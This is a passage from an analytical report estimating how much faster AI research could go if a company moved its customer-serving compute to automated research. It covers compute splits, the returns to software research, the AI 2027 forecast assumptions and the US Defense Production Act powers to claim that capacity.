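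A sudden switch may also have a lower λ than history would suggest. A company that hires people over several years has time to form teams and divide up the problems, but a redirected fleet would arrive within hours. Ho and Whitfill note that the standard model sets no hard limit on parallel work, so with enough researchers it predicts almost instant progress. But even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. If each experiment takes two weeks and depends on the result of the one before, a company can complete at most six in twelve weeks, however many agents it has.

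### From faster research to better models

How much more capable models become depends on both how much research output rises and how long the increase lasts. If output rises to 1.67 times its old level for three months, the company does work that would have taken five months at the old pace, so it gains two months. If output rises to 1.3 times its old level for the same period, the company gains just under one month.

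Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to convert this into capability. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less training compute to reach a given level of performance. One estimate they cite is that it triples every year. They then use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), and they assume better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

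Algorithms that triple in efficiency each year therefore add about 7.1 points a year, or 1.8 points in three months. Research at 1.67 times the old pace would add about 3.0 points in the same three months, an extra 1.2. Some estimates put efficiency growth as high as tenfold a year, which would raise the extra gain to about 2.5 points. For comparison, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a 164. Three months of faster research could thus add roughly the gap between two leading models, which would matter in a close race but would not be transformative.

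The company would not gain these points at once, because it first has to train a model with the new methods, which takes chips away from agents and experiments. Some of the gain could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think agents will help most with work that a computer can quickly check, such as making inference cheaper, and less with new model designs, which are costly to test.

Measures of activity can overstate progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that the lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Technical workers in a survey by the evaluation group METR said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The two figures cover different people, but an eightfold increase in merged code is no reason to expect an eightfold increase in research.

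### In months of ordinary growth

Another way to judge a redirection is to ask how long the company would otherwise have waited for the same compute. If its compute normally grows by a factor of *g* each year, and the redirection multiplies R&D compute by *m*, the wait in months is

12 × ln(*m*) / ln(*g*)

The table uses two growth rates from Epoch AI, about fourfold a year for OpenAI and 2.6-fold for the world's total capacity.

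| Increase in R&D compute | Wait at fourfold growth | Wait at 2.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1.9 months | 2.8 months |
| 1.4 times | 2.9 months | 4.2 months |
| 2 times | 6.0 months | 8.7 months |

OpenAI's compute spending has tripled each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, while its computing power has grown faster. At the rate spending has grown, a doubling equals about seven and a half months of growth.

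These figures measure compute, but research effort also depends on staff, so it grows at a different rate. Ho and Whitfill's estimates for OpenAI imply that compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. With their weights of two-thirds for compute and one-third for staff, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, doubling research effort through redirection would equal about seven months of ordinary growth, and raising it by 30% would equal a little under three months.

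Redirecting its fleet immediately gives a company the research capacity it would otherwise have had seven months later. That does not put its research seven months ahead, because it has not yet discovered anything new. If it returned the chips to customers after three months, it would have gained roughly three months' work at the old pace, or less if the parallel-work penalty is steep.

A redirection may save more months in future, because the leading companies cannot outgrow the world's supply of chips for long. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years, and their growth would then have to slow towards the world's rate. At 2.6-fold annual growth, doubling research compute would save nearly nine months, compared with six at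 fourfold growth.

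## Would the gain be a single step or compound?

Redirecting the fleet raises research effort once, when the company moves the chips. After that, research keeps getting faster only if its results make the fleet more productive. Better software can do this because it lets the same chips run more agents, which can then improve the software again. If this loop accelerates while the number of chips stays fixed, it is called a software intelligence explosion.

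### More agents from the same chips

The price of AI at a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). In September 2026, Epoch AI put the decline at 13-fold a year. The rate varies widely by task. An earlier study cited in *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

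A company with a fixed fleet would get only part of this gain, because better chips and competition between providers also lower prices. If software accounts for half of a five- to tenfold yearly fall in prices, measured in doublings, the same fleet could run 2.2 to 3.2 times as many equally capable agents each year as it did the year before.

Threefold growth a year means almost 10% more agents each month. A fleet that starts with 300,000 agents could run about 395,000 after three months and 900,000 after a year. The company could also keep the number constant and give each agent a bigger model or more time to reason.

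Much of this growth would happen without a redirection, since agents on research chips benefit from better software too. Suppose the redirection makes both research and efficiency growth 1.67 times as fast. After three months the fleet could run about 475,000 agents, 20% more than at the old pace. If labour has a weight of a third and the elasticity of substitution is 1, those extra agents raise research output by only about 6%. In a redirection this short, nearly all of the gain comes from the initial step.

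### The threshold

Over a longer period, the strength of the loop matters more. Economists often describe it with a formula for how fast software improves:

growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ / *A*^β

*A* is software efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. *E* is research effort, λ reflects the penalty for working in parallel, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The returns to software research, *r*, equal λ/β. When research effort doubles, efficiency eventually doubles *r* times.

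Now suppose that agents do all the research and that doubling efficiency also doubles the number of agents the fleet can run. *E* then rises in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). This rate increases over time if *r* is above 1 and decreases if *r* is below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's names for these outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle". Software keeps improving in a fizzle, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

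The table shows how many months a company needs to reach a given number of doublings at normal starting effort and at twice that effort. It assumes that λ is 1, that the chips never change and that the first doubling takes six months at normal effort. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one, which is 1.35 times when *r* is 0.7 and 0.85 times when *r* is 1.3.

| Doublings of efficiency | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 0.7, double effort | *r* = 1.3 | *r* = 1.3, double effort |
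|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 25 | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| 5 | 59 | 30 | 22 | 11 |
| 10 | 321 | 160 | 32 | 16 |

Doubling the starting effort halves the time needed to reach any given level of software efficiency, but it doesn't change *r*. When *r* is 0.7, progress still slows down, and the company's lead levels off at about five times the efficiency its software would otherwise have had at the same date. When *r* is 1.3, the lead keeps widening. The formula gives infinite efficiency after 41 months, or 20 with double the effort, so it must stop being realistic before then.

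### Estimates of the returns

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate *r* in two ways. One measures research effort by the number of published papers and compares its growth with that of software efficiency. The central estimates are above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty is large enough that the estimates range from below 1 to above it.

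Their other method uses OpenAI's research effort from 2022 to 2025, which grew about 3.2-fold a year, as calculated earlier. They put the growth in software efficiency at threefold a year. These are continuous growth rates of 1.15 for effort and 1.1 for efficiency, so *r* is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96.

That figure comes from a period when compute was growing fast. With a fixed fleet, only labour can grow. Ho and Whitfill show that if the elasticity of substitution is 1, *r* must be multiplied by labour's weight, which cuts it to a third. If the elasticity is below 1, the shortage of experiment compute eventually stops the loop whatever *r* is.

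The result also depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The table shows the OpenAI calculation at these rates.

| Growth in software efficiency per year | *r* while compute grows | *r* with fixed experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 0.2 |
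| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

With fixed experiment compute, efficiency would have to rise more than thirtyfold a year for *r* to pass 1. The true returns could be higher, because the calculation leaves out academic research that OpenAI built on. Academic staff and compute probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so counting them would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise the estimate of *r*.

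But past progress may be a poor guide to what a fixed fleet can do, because some algorithms help more as training runs get bigger. Ho describes an experiment comparing the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a training run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A company whose training runs stop growing would no longer get this kind of gain automatically. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls such algorithms weak evidence that past progress is misleading about the future, and says they could support either side of the debate about an explosion.

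Better training data probably explains much of the rest. A tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, but their designs don't look that different. A redirected fleet is well suited to making training data, since models write it through inference. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities for 3% of the training compute by learning from that model's output. This method is a good way to copy a strong model with little compute, but it is less clear how much it helps build a stronger one.

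Forethought's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that many of the model's inputs are guesses, and that half the inputs to one key estimate came from asking five lab employees.

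A redirection in 2026 would also fall far short of the scenario. If software has supplied half of recent progress, it would have to improve six times as fast as usual to deliver three years of progress in one year without more hardware. Giving a fleet to today's agents would at best roughly double the pace.

Even returns above 1 may not be enough for an explosion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that a company can use only so much research effort at once, however many agents it has. The limit depends on its tools for dividing work among agents and combining the results. If these tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual threshold of 1 applies. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, or research settles at a faster but steady rate of growth.

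Trammell expects agents to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records. That could raise the limit a great deal, but only once. Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time.

### Next year's chips

The iteration above assumes a constant fleet, but a company that keeps selling can expect its fleet to grow. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release.

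Scarce compute came up in ten interviews as a reason to keep such models internal. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, or $10 per dollar of compute. If that guess is right, a chip is worth more in research than in serving Anthropic's customers, who pay about $6 for each dollar of serving compute. But the need for revenue and investors also came up in ten interviews, as a reason to keep selling.

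Revenue helps AI companies get chips partly because lenders count on it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind one Anthropic expansion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for Google chips that Anthropic leases for five years, and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. When Anthropic announced the plan in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, so lenders committed more than $5 for each dollar of annual revenue.

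A company that stopped selling could probably keep the chips it had already leased as long as it kept paying, but new deals would be much harder to get. Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, covers part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The interest rate is 5.75% on the largest part that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the part it doesn't. Lenders would surely charge a company with no sales more than that, and Broadcom might not offer its support again.

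A simple model shows the trade-off over two years. Suppose two companies each have a fleet that starts at 100 units and normally grows 2.5-fold a year, which is how fast the computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing, according to Epoch AI. One company keeps serving customers, while the other stops at once, receives and pays for the chips it has ordered for the next 12 months, and then gets no more. The table shows the units each has for research.

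| Time | Keeps selling, 27% of chips serve customers | Keeps selling, 50% serve customers | Stops selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 73 | 50 | 100 |
| 6 months | 115 | 79 | 158 |
| 12 months | 183 | 125 | 250 |
| 18 months | 289 | 198 | 250 |
| 24 months | 456 | 313 | 250 |
| Total over two years, in unit-years | 418 | 286 | 414 |

With Anthropic's split, the company that keeps selling does more research per month than the company that redirects its fleet after about 16 months, and slightly more in total over the two years. It also ends with a much bigger fleet and has two years of revenue. With OpenAI's 2025 split, the company that keeps selling takes about 21 months to overtake the other's monthly research and does much less research in total.

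In the model, the company that stops serving customers keeps all its chips in the second year. This assumption favors that company, since Anthropic's cash would run out after about 15 months.

A three-month redirection puts fewer future chips at risk, but a small reduction in the future fleet would still cancel the gain. With Anthropic's split, the redirection adds 7.6 unit-years of research, and the company loses more than that if its second-year fleet is over 2.5% smaller as a result. With OpenAI's split, the threshold is about 7%. Anthropic's threshold falls to 1.3% with fourfold growth, which is how fast its compute spending is rising according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

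These totals give early and late months of research equal weight. If *r* is well above 1, early research is worth more, and a company might sensibly give up later chips for it. Most of the fixed-fleet estimates of *r* are below 1, in which case the head start matters less and less while the missing chips matter more. A company that expected a rival to pull ahead within months might still make the trade.

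### Practice in the world

Customers also supply data and feedback. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practice. The internet has plenty of advice on raising money for a company, for example, but few records of people doing it. Coding is the exception, because the written code is the work itself.

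Reed considers several ways around this. A model that learns from fewer examples still needs some, and for many tasks there are none. Simulations don't solve the problem either, because a model can't tell whether success in a simulation would carry over to a task it doesn't understand, and a simulated market can't show what real buyers want. A company could try to build a model that learns on the job, but it would need a wide range of real problems to test the method.

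Some evidence suggests that tests inside a lab can mislead. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a coding test. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported trying six models on its own staff's work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two that lead its benchmark index.

Davidson replies in Transformer that AI research is a special case, because the companies that build the models also produce the relevant data, mainly examples of how their own staff do research. This seems right for much of the work. An agent can test whether a training method is faster by training a model, without involving customers, but it can't test in the same way whether the new model is better at accounting.

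Reed and Davidson can therefore both be right. A company that withdrew from customers could get much better at AI research while its models improved more slowly at other work. That would make its customers harder to win back and a sudden leap in every field at once less likely.

A company that redirects its fleet for a few months would probably lose little data. It keeps the data it already has and could still serve a small, varied group of customers. About 9,600 randomly chosen tasks are enough to measure a success rate to within one percentage point, however large the customer base. Measuring 1,000 kinds of work separately would take nearly 10 million tasks, which is still probably a small part of a large company's traffic.

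## What do scenario forecasts assume about serving compute?

The best-known forecasts of a sudden acceleration in AI research do not rely on companies cutting off customers. In the most detailed one, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain keeps serving customers while its research fleet grows larger than the fleet that serves them. Most of the others model total computing capacity and include little detail on how a company divides it.

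The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario runs month by month from 2025, when AI agents are weak, to December 2027, when AI reaches superintelligence, meaning it is far better than the best humans at every mental task.

### OpenBrain's chips

The scenario's numbers come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). The table's fourth column is Dean's totals multiplied by the share serving customers. The last column shows how many weeks OpenBrain would need without AI to match the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with AI.

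| Period | Total H100e | Share serving customers | H100e serving customers | Research agents | Tokens per second per agent | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 million | 30% | 0.3 million | – | – | – |
| 2026 | 4 million | 28% | 1.1 million | – | – | – |
| Early 2027 | 7 million | 20% | 1.4 million | 300,000 | 230 | 4 |
| Spring 2027 | 9 million | 19% | 1.7 million | 400,000 | 290 | 10 |
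| Summer 2027 | 12 million | 18% | 2.2 million | 500,000 | 360 | 50 |
| Late 2027 | 15 million | 13% | 2.0 million | 600,000 | 430 | 2,000 |

The number of chips OpenBrain uses to serve customers rises until the last quarter of 2027, then falls by only about 200,000 H100e, a little over 1% of its fleet. Between 2026 and late 2027, OpenBrain adds 11 million H100e and uses about 8% of them to serve customers. This is close to the plan described earlier, in which a company gives all its new chips to research.

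The share of OpenBrain's compute used for experiments rises the most, from 6% in 2026 to 35% in late 2027, and the amount of experiment compute grows about 22-fold. The share for training runs falls by 20 percentage points and the share for serving falls by 15. OpenBrain starts no large pretraining runs in 2027 and mostly keeps improving an existing model.

Running the agents takes only 6% of the fleet. Dean keeps this share low because a larger share would supply more research labour than the remaining chips could run experiments for. The production function describes the same limit.

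Dean argues briefly that the customer share falls because OpenBrain delays releasing its best models, which are very useful for its own research, and because its internal needs grow faster than its sales. Dean calls the whole breakdown "a best guess not an informed forecast".

OpenBrain would also have to earn enough to pay for the plan. Dean projects revenue of $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, so yearly revenue per H100e serving customers would have to rise from about $40,000 to $78,000. That looks achievable. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $68 billion at an annual rate, which is already around $78,000 per H100e if its serving fleet was about as large as OpenAI's was at the end of 2025.

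OpenBrain's speed-up hardly depends on the falling customer share. If serving had kept its 28% share in late 2027 and the extra compute had all come from experiments, experiments would have had 20% of the fleet instead of 35%. Even if research slowed in proportion, the speed-up would be about 1,100 times instead of 2,000.

### Agents, speed and the compute limit

Dean's forecast assumes a reasonable number of agents but an optimistic speed. In early 2027, 300,000 agents share about 400,000 H100e, or 1.3 each. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run probably used the equivalent of one to five H100s each. But Dean's agents produce 230 tokens per second, while OpenAI's averaged 41. OpenBrain would therefore get about 4 to 21 times as many tokens as OpenAI did from the same rated capacity.

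Some of that gap may arise because OpenAI's average includes time agents spent waiting for a program to finish. Dean also assumes that OpenBrain has its own inference chips, with twice as much memory bandwidth per H100e as an H100.

At least one large model needs less memory per agent than Dean's forecast assumes. Dean assumes that an agent needs 25 gigabytes of cache for a history of 20,000 tokens. Quilici and colleagues tested DeepSeek sessions with histories more than five times as long, and a server with 1.5 terabytes of memory held 196 of them. If the model's weights took up half of that memory, each session needed about 4 gigabytes. DeepSeek's model is much smaller than the one Dean had in mind, which explains part of the difference.

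The story has 200,000 agents in March 2027 and 300,000 in September, somewhat fewer than Dean's table. The March agents do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. They make OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast, because coding is just one part of research and experiments take time.

With equal weights, more labour alone can give a fourfold speed-up if the elasticity of substitution is 0.7, but at most a threefold one if it is 0.61. The later speed-ups of 50 and 2,000 exceed the ceiling even at an elasticity of 0.83. They require agents that choose and interpret experiments far better than people do, an ability that forecasters call research taste. A company that redirected its fleet in 2026 would get more agents without improving their research taste.

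These speed-ups also apply only to algorithms. *AI 2027* attributes about half of ordinary AI progress to growth in compute, which agents don't accelerate. When algorithms improve ten times as fast, overall progress is only about five times as fast.

### Inference Magazine's objection

Inference Magazine argued in early 2025 that many accounts of an intelligence explosion count the same chips twice. In these accounts, a company trains an automated researcher on a large cluster and then runs millions of copies of it there. But if the copies occupy the cluster, the company has nowhere to train the next model, which self-improvement requires.

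The copies must therefore take chips from another use. Inference Magazine guesses that a lab spends about 60% of its compute on serving customers, 30% on training the next model and 10% on experiments. A more detailed version splits the remaining 40% into 20% for the biggest training run, 10% for experiments and 10% for other work such as generating data and testing safety. The magazine calls the numbers extremely rough.

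Once compute is set aside for customers and training, the automated researchers would compete with experiments for the rest. Inference Magazine argues that labs have plenty of ideas but too little compute to test them. A research cluster costs billions of dollars, while a researcher costs a few hundred thousand to a few million a year, so a lab that ran out of ideas could cheaply hire more people. A well-run lab should therefore always have more ideas than it can test.

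On this view, an automated researcher whose ideas are slightly worse than the best human's is useless, because running it uses up chips and testing its ideas displaces tests of better ones. The same reasoning applies to hiring another person. A lab should run no copies until their ideas are better than those of its best people, and it may have trouble telling when that has happened.

Inference Magazine allows for two ways around the problem. Agents might learn to predict the results of experiments so well that the lab could skip many of them. Agents might also come to need much less compute to run. If they needed half as much, a lab could run the same number of agents and use the freed chips for experiments.

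The objection doesn't address serving chips, the biggest block of compute, though it is right about training clusters. By the magazine's split, moving all the serving chips to research would multiply R&D compute by 2.5 without taking anything from training or experiments. The magazine would keep them serving customers because profits from customers pay for research. That is a good argument against redirecting the chips for years, but a much weaker one against redirecting them for three months at a company with as much cash as Anthropic.

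The conclusion that labs should run no copies depends heavily on the assumption that experiments get 10% of a lab's compute. Shifting 5% of the lab's compute from experiments to agents would eliminate half of the experiments in that case, but only an eighth if experiments had 40%. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so agents would have displaced a much smaller share of them than the magazine assumed.

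OpenAI has also found agents worth running even though their ideas are not yet better than its staff's. It uses them mostly for code, technical help and monitoring. Inference Magazine had expected such agents to add little, because writing code is a small part of a researcher's job. OpenAI's figures do not show how much the agents speed up research, so the magazine could still be right.

### The splits against the record

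Dean's forecast for the share of compute used to serve customers was too low for 2025 but close to Anthropic's actual share in 2026. The table compares the forecast shares with the spending shares calculated earlier.

| Year | Dean | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 33% | 26% | Unknown |
| 2025 | 30% | 50% | 44% (first half) |
| 2026 | 28% | Unknown | 27% (first half) |

The match in 2026 is partly luck. Dean based the forecast on OpenAI and expected the customer share to drift down from 2024, but OpenAI's share nearly doubled in a year. Inference Magazine's 60% is higher than any of the recorded shares.

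OpenAI's split affects whether its customers would lose chips or only get a smaller share of a growing fleet. If OpenAI has 7 million H100e at the start of 2027 and half of them serve customers, it starts the year with 3.5 million serving chips. To end the year with OpenBrain's 2 million, it would have to take more than 40% of those chips away from customers. A company with Anthropic's split could get to 2 million serving chips without taking any away.

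Dean's 4% for experiments in 2024 also looks far too low beside Epoch AI's finding. Part of the difference is probably in definitions, since Dean's 40% for training runs may include work on models that OpenAI never released, and Epoch AI seems to count such work as experiments. If experiments already had 35% of a leading company's compute in 2026, their compute would grow less than fourfold by late 2027, in line with the fleet, rather than 22-fold. That smaller increase would slow OpenBrain's research more than keeping the customer share constant would.

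The forecast of total compute has held up well. Dean expected 18 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million had been sold and 16 million were running. OpenAI is projected to have 7 million at the end of 2026, which is what Dean expected the leading company to have in early 2027.

Dean's figures for Google and Meta involve a much bigger internal shift than OpenBrain's. Dean estimates that Google used about 30% of its AI chips to develop and serve its most advanced AI in late 2024, and forecasts that it will use 90% by the end of 2027. Meta's share rises from 30% to 80%. Epoch AI estimates that both companies were at about half at the end of 2025, so both shares have been rising. But Dean gives no reason why they would rise as far as forecast, and 90% would be hard for Google to reach while it rents so many chips to Anthropic.

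*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) checked the rest of the scenario and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Compute was mostly on schedule, and OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at an annual rate of about $20 billion compared with the predicted $18 billion. AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated how much it was helping at the start. These results fit the view that the scenario's weakest assumption is how much research a given number of chips and agents can produce, rather than how many chips there will be.

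### Forecasts built on total compute

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model is a precursor to *AI 2027*. As *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes it, Davidson used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much training compute an AI would need to do every task that people do. In Davidson's model, research consists of many tasks, and AI automates more of them as it improves. The automated share, the compute for running AI workers and the compute for experiments together determine how fast software improves.

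In Davidson's model, a redirection would increase one or both of those compute inputs. The forecast date depends mainly on how quickly the total grows. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, would arrive in 2040. Both compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and with updated figures the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

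*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, builds on the same approach and simulates how the economy divides compute between training and inference. It therefore calculates the split that Dean guessed. But because it models a whole economy, it cannot show how one company would treat its customers in a race. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, *GATE* predicts AGI in 2034 with its middle settings.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder forecast in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In a passage that Inference Magazine quotes, he describes 100 million automated researchers who plan each experiment with the equivalent of centuries of thought. They can train 100,000 models as good as GPT-4 in a year to test new designs.

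A workforce that large would need far more chips than any existing fleet has. At one to five H100s per agent, 100 million agents would need 100 million to 500 million H100e. Dean expects the world to have 100 million at the end of 2027, and the leading company to have at most a fifth of them. Aschenbrenner's number would be more realistic if each agent did the work of many people or if better software let agents run on much less compute. Taking chips from customers would do little to close the gap. If half of a company's fleet serves customers and the other half already runs agents, moving the customer half to agents at most doubles the capacity for them.

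*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded Aschenbrenner's essay in June 2026. It rated his prediction of AGI by 2027 as still open, because coding agents were strong but nobody had shown an AI doing research from start to finish on its own. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher, March 2028, is slightly later than Aschenbrenner's date. The scorecard also rated his prediction of a formal US government project to build AGI as open. It put AI revenue well behind his rough projection of $100 billion a year, with Anthropic at $19 billion to $20 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter was more than three times that, so the gap has narrowed a lot.

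Forethought's work on a software intelligence explosion holds the stock of chips fixed, so in that model, redirecting inference chips to research would only add research effort at the start. Davidson, who now works at Forethought, told Transformer that limited compute was "the strongest objection" to an explosion and could stop one fairly early.

The AI Futures Project's newer model, from December 2025, puts more weight on experiments as a bottleneck than *AI 2027* did. In its three stages, AI automates coding, then research taste, and finally improves itself without people. No stage requires a company to take chips from customers. Once AI does the coding, further improvements in coding matter less and less because experiments cannot keep up. Redirected chips would therefore be most useful for running experiments.

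The new model's middle estimate for full coding automation is three to five years later than the old model's, mostly because the new model assumes that AI speeds up research less before that point. In February 2026, Kokotajlo expected full coding automation in 2029 and superintelligence about a year later. Eli Lifland expected full coding automation in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years after that.

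Lifland is also uncertain how soon superintelligence would follow full coding automation. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that it arrives within a year, and Lifland raises this to 30%. One reason for the increase is that a lab with a vast supply of labour could switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. A lab that could do this would have less need for the chips that serve its customers, except to run more agents.

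### Would a lab withhold its best model?

In *AI 2027*, compute shifts from customers to internal research mainly because OpenBrain stops releasing its best models. In January 2027, it has a new model, Agent-2, that triples the pace of its research. OpenBrain cites safety for keeping the model private, but its real reason is to concentrate on research. Customers can still use the older models.

Competition ends this policy after about six months. In July, rival companies release models nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, a version of its newer model that costs a tenth as much to run. A smaller model lets a company compete for customers without using many more chips to serve them, since the same serving fleet can handle about ten times as much work.

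In the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that the actual lead among American companies is zero to two months. A company with a lead that short could not hold back a model for half a year without falling behind in the market. To do so, it would have to accept losing customers, or expect its research to speed up enough to extend its lead.

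Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, told Transformer in 2025 that labs were not hiding models much better than the ones they had released. A company's valuation depends on investors believing that it has the best technology, so hiding a better model would hurt its valuation. Davidson agreed that this could change once AI systems do most of the research, because a company would then gain more from using a private model for research than from selling access to it.

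OpenAI has since announced hundreds of mathematical results from a model it had not released, so a company can impress investors without selling access to the model. This weakens Erdil's argument somewhat. But OpenAI kept serving its released models, so the announcement is not evidence that it redirected compute from customers to research.

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Veld (2026) imagines three leading companies competing for customers and investment in early 2027, without a long period of secrecy. Their flagship agents do everything from filing taxes to writing code. With the leaders this close together, Veld's version looks more likely than OpenBrain's six months of secrecy, at least until AI gives one company a clear advantage in research.

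### Governments in the scenarios

The largest redirections in *AI 2027* come from governments. In mid-2026, China's leadership merges the country's AI research into one group led by a fictional company, DeepCent. The group soon uses almost half of China's AI chips, and by August 2027 nearly all of them. Some of those chips would previously have served other Chinese companies' customers, though *AI 2027* gives no number.

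The US government is more cautious. In February 2027 officials raise the idea of nationalising OpenBrain, but the president only adds security requirements to the company's defence contract. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, expects strong pressure on governments to step in once AI masters cyberwarfare, but does not predict full nationalisation.

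The AI Futures Project's more recent proposals would have governments slow research down. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In that scenario, it would arrive in 2030 if they did not act. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo gave the example of a rule that would reserve 80% of compute for customers and leave 20% for R&D, nearly the reverse of Anthropic's split.

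In *AI 2027*, the White House also prepares for the possibility that China catches up. It could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to transfer data centres from OpenBrain's American rivals to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, or 2.5 times as much. If OpenBrain instead redirected every chip serving its customers that summer, its other work would have only 1.2 times as much compute.

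## Could a government take over the capacity?

The United States government could probably make AI companies hand over much of the capacity that serves their customers, as long as it needed the capacity for national defence and paid for it. It would have more difficulty making a company's researchers work on a programme of its choosing, and it has no clear power to seize data centres in peacetime. In 2026, officials threatened to use emergency powers against Anthropic, forced two of its models off the market, and reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause some research, but none of these actions involved taking chips.

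### Rated orders

The main law is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. Its central section, titled *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code, lets the president make companies accept defence orders and put them ahead of other work. It also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as national defence requires.

Agencies use the priority power by placing rated orders, marked either DO or the more urgent DX. A supplier has to fill a rated order before its ordinary ones, even if that means diverting goods nearly ready for another customer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), a supplier has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, but an emergency order can require an answer within six hours. The Commerce Department amended these rules in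 2024, so the deadlines may have changed.

Suppose the Pentagon placed a rated order for enough access to Claude to run 100,000 research agents. Anthropic could not refuse on the grounds that its chips were busy with other customers. It would have to lower those customers' usage limits until it could supply the agents. If it needed more chips to fill the order, it would pass the rating on to Amazon or Google, which would have to put Anthropic's request ahead of their own unrated work.

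The penalties for refusing look small. According to SkyWater Technology's *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), a chipmaker's guide for its suppliers, a wilful violation can bring a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. Anthropic earned $10,000 about every five seconds in the third quarter of 2026. But the government can also ask a court to make a supplier stop all other work until it has filled its rated orders, which for an AI company would amount to a full redirection of its fleet.

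### Does the Act cover computing?

The Act's definitions are broad enough to cover most of what an AI company does. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, "facilities" include all types of buildings and the services relating to their use, which should include a data centre. "Services" include any effort needed to develop or use a "critical technology item", and the president can designate any technology as critical.

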